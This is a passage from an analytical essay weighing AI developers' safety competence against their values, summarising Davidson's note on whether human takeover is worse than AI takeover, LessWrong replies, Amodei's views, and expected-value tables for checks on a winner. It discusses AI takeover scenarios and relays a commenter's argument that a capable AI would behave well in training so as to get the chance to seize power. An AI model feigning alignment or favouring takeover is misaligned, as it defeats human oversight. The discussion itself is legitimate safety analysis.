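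Supporters can also say that rivals with very different politics can agree on survival, but those rivals could probably also agree to reject a ruler whose world would be worse than no world at all. This case therefore counts against the survival-only standard as an account of success. It is less of a problem for the standard as a rule of thumb, because the two give the same advice about competence whenever V is above U.

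The existential standard only partly avoids the mistake. It counts AI takeover and permanent tyranny as equal failures, so if a developer's victory would always end in one or the other, its competence makes no difference under this standard.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Tom Davidson thinks a human takeover might well be worse than an AI takeover. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, starts by comparing an average person with an average AI. He says people fall far short of their own moral standards, and he finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest. He attributes the difference to what each has been rewarded for. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from them today. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI much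 more closely than a society can monitor its members.

But neither an average AI nor an average person would be the one to seize power, so Davidson compares the AIs and people who would. We know roughly how much human values vary, but future AI could have almost any values. AI could therefore be better than people on average and still be worse among those who would seize power. Suppose half of all people score 1 for their values and half score 3, while an AI has an even chance of scoring 9 or −3. The AI's average is 3 and the human average is 2. But if only those who score below 2 would seize power, a person who did so would score 1 and an AI would score −3.

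Davidson thinks this picture is too simple because whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it accepts correction and respects the law than on how good its long-term goals are. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it cooperative, but they might still have made it care about roughly the right things. He also doubts that AI would have completely alien goals, since he thinks people and AI systems use similar concepts to understand the world.

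Selection also makes the human candidates worse, because a person who ends up ruling the world is more likely than average to have the dark triad traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and lack of empathy. Such a ruler might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI that cared about something strange might ignore people's suffering, but it would have little reason to seek it. Davidson admits that many ruthless people behave badly to get ahead and might behave better once they had everything. An AI able to take over would also be less likely than a human ruler to blunder, for instance by mishandling threats, though the human could ask AI for advice.

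His largest worry is that future AI will probably learn much more from automated tasks, which reward finishing on schedule or using resources efficiently, and comparatively less from people who reward kindness. An AI with those drives might waste most of the future. Even so, he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover".

Some LessWrong replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* reject even this tentative conclusion. One commenter thought Davidson's arguments implied that human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty, and said that several people who had considered the question earlier had concluded the same. Another objected to using the good behaviour of today's models as evidence, arguing that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals, because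 it would know that this was how to get the chance.

A third commenter argued that AI is much more likely to cause human extinction than a human ruler is, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Someone replied that past conquerors needed soldiers and subjects, whereas a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone else with machines he liked better. The first commenter thought that most human desires involve other humans, even if a ruler only wants them to cower. That suggests people would survive under a dictator, but it gives little reason to expect their lives to go well.

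One commenter suggested that a dictator's cruelty would be mostly local. Few people care strongly about what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out quite well while the people near the ruler suffered. Another commenter asked why a power-hungry ruler would leave those galaxies to anyone else, when he could send machines to collect all the matter they reached and store it as energy for his own use. Someone who judges the future mainly by what happens across the universe has to decide which of these rulers is more typical, with little historical evidence to go on because no ruler has had that choice.

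Much of the disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. One commenter thought Davidson was right if it is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be. Davidson's argument is strongest if alignment is easy, but few AI takeovers would happen in that case. Yet a developer's skill can prevent a takeover only if alignment is achievable. As another commenter pointed out, the relevant comparison is between worlds where people only just solved alignment and worlds where they only just failed. An AI from a near miss might keep some human values. The U used to choose between two developers should therefore be higher than the U for AI takeovers in general, but these replies don't establish that it is higher than V.

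Even readers who accept Davidson's conclusion should usually want the winner to be competent. He compares an AI takeover with a human takeover, but V covers every future in which humanity survives, including many in which the winner never rules anyone. Suppose a company that keeps its AI under control has a 20% chance of turning its lead into lasting power. If the future is otherwise worth 0.1 and an AI takeover is worth 0, V falls below U only if the winner's rule would be worth less than −0.4, which is far worse than extinction.

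The same calculation gives a much less reassuring result for a government, which already has an army and police. If its leaders had a 60% chance of making their power permanent, V would be negative if their rule was worth less than about −0.07.

### Must democracies win?

The values reason is therefore strongest when applied to states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei shares Dean Ball's worry that AI could free rulers from needing people to carry out their orders. AI could fly huge swarms of armed drones, read everyone's messages to find dissent, and tailor propaganda to each person. Amodei also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could make a lead impossible to close, and he wants to make sure that no authoritarian country gets such a lead.

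Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the most dangerous potential abuser of AI, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies, including his own. He recommends refusing to sell China chips or the equipment to make them, and giving democracies AI for defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a government against its own citizens. Anthropic would gain commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, so he has an interest in this advice, but a simple sales pitch would not rank democracies as the second-greatest danger.

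His confidence that the risks can be overcome helps explain why he gives this danger priority. People who expect any likely winner to keep its AI under control would choose between developers mainly by their values.

Tomás B. (2025) questioned the premise in the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (USG is the US government). He is a citizen of neither country and noticed that people in the industry seemed to treat the superiority of an American AGI "as an axiom". He asked them to justify it and to describe life for a non-citizen under each system. This is a fair challenge, since a government can respect its own voters' rights and still care little about foreigners, who make up most of humanity.

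Erich Grunewald answered that China's censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about warning signs and reckless decisions. Voters, courts, a free press and nonprofits in the West could also push for safer policies or stop somebody from using early AGI to seize power. On his account, the same institutions support both reasons, because warning signs and regulation affect survival and limits on power affect what happens afterwards. Jackson Wagner added that China had a much smaller community working on AI safety. Mitchell Porter pointed to a 2024 review that counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, so the gap may be smaller than it looks from outside.

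Others gave reasons to prefer China or to be indifferent. One commenter expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States would. Wagner agreed that Xi Jinping seemed to believe sincerely in reducing inequality, but he thought the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong was a bad sign in someone who might control the future. Another commenter, sanyer, argued that any group controlling superintelligence would have such an advantage over the rest of its country that democratic checks would collapse.

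If sanyer is right, Grunewald's institutions matter mainly before anyone wins. They can expose a dangerous model or stop an official from gathering too much power, but they can't restrain a leader who no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A democracy would still offer a better chance of a good outcome than an autocracy, because its leaders face more obstacles to gaining that much power. The size of that advantage depends on the condition of those institutions at the time, and Amodei himself says that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

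An autocracy could also be more cautious, because a ruling party that wants above all to keep power has a strong reason not to build something that might take it away. Suppose this caution gave humanity a 90% chance of survival under a Chinese winner, against 70% under a hurried American one. If U is 0, the American winner would still be better if the future under it were more than 1.29 times as good as the future under the Chinese one. Many people would expect a free society to be better than a permanent one-party state by more than that. Someone who thinks that sanyer is right about superintelligence, and that AI's owners would rule either country, might expect a smaller difference.

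### How often do the two reasons conflict?

A developer that gives up money and position to protect other people is more likely to share power after winning, so willingness to make such sacrifices should link good values with competence at keeping humanity alive. The AI Safety Index fits this expectation. None of its five highest-scoring companies beat another of the five on existential safety while doing worse on governance. However, the same experts often graded both, and a company that publishes a lot can score well on both without having better intentions.

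The stronger such a link is, the more it helps. If the two traits followed bell curves and were independent, the safer of any two developers would have the worse values half the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen a third of the time, and with 0.8, about a fifth. Many of these conflicts would be too small to matter.

The link between good values and safety is weakest for the winners people fear most, because a would-be dictator is careful for his own sake. A better-intentioned developer that rushes to beat him becomes the greater threat to humanity's survival.

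No one has shown a clear conflict between safety competence and good values among today's companies. Anthropic's estimated safety lead over OpenAI is small, and outsiders disagree about which has the better values. xAI did badly on both safety and governance. The three Chinese companies in the index all scored below 0.9 out of 4.3, so for someone who accepts Amodei's view of the CCP, safety and values currently favour the same side. That could change if the Chinese government took over China's leading AI project and ran it much more carefully than the companies run theirs now.

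### Checks on whoever wins

When safety competence and good values favor different developers, limits on the winner's power can reduce the conflict. Suppose a tyranny is worth −0.2, any other surviving future is worth 0.3, and an AI takeover is worth 0. Developer A offers a 90% chance of survival, but 40% of its surviving futures are tyrannies. Developer B offers a 70% chance, and 10% of its surviving futures are tyrannies. B is then the better choice, with an expected value of 0.175 to A's 0.09. Now suppose courts, auditors and rival powers prevent three-quarters of these tyrannies without affecting survival. A's expected value rises to 0.225 and B's to about 0.20, so A becomes slightly better.

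| Case | Developer | Tyranny if humanity survives | V | Value of victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | A | 40% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| No checks | B | 10% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| With checks | A | 10% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| With checks | B | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.20 |

B is the better winner without checks, but checks make A the better winner. They help A far more because it was more likely to become a tyrant, and once they remove most of that danger, A's greater skill outweighs B's better values. Checks would be worth having even if they halved the chance of survival under A, but under B only if that chance stayed above about 61%. A developer with good values could therefore reasonably object to checks that seriously slowed its safety work.

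Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise consider good governance essential for reducing the danger from aligned AGI. They also recommend making AI more robust and developing AI control, methods to limit the harm a system can do even if its goals are bad. Amodei proposes that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products as propaganda, or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He worries that fully autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button" and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee these weapons directly.

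These measures mostly restrain companies and democratic governments. No similar measure could bind the CCP from inside China, and Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, though he wants a global taboo on its worst uses. He thinks only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against an AI-armed autocracy. But if several powers held such AI, each might still be able to repress its own people, so a balance of power between states would protect people from foreign governments better than from their own.

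Checks on the developer also don't help if somebody steals its AI. One LessWrong commenter imagined a company that refuses to use its models for dangerous research but fails to protect their weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. The new owner would be whoever was able and willing to rob a large company, or perhaps the US government, and the commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover. The company's good values would make no difference, and the thief would benefit from the company's skill at making AI obedient.
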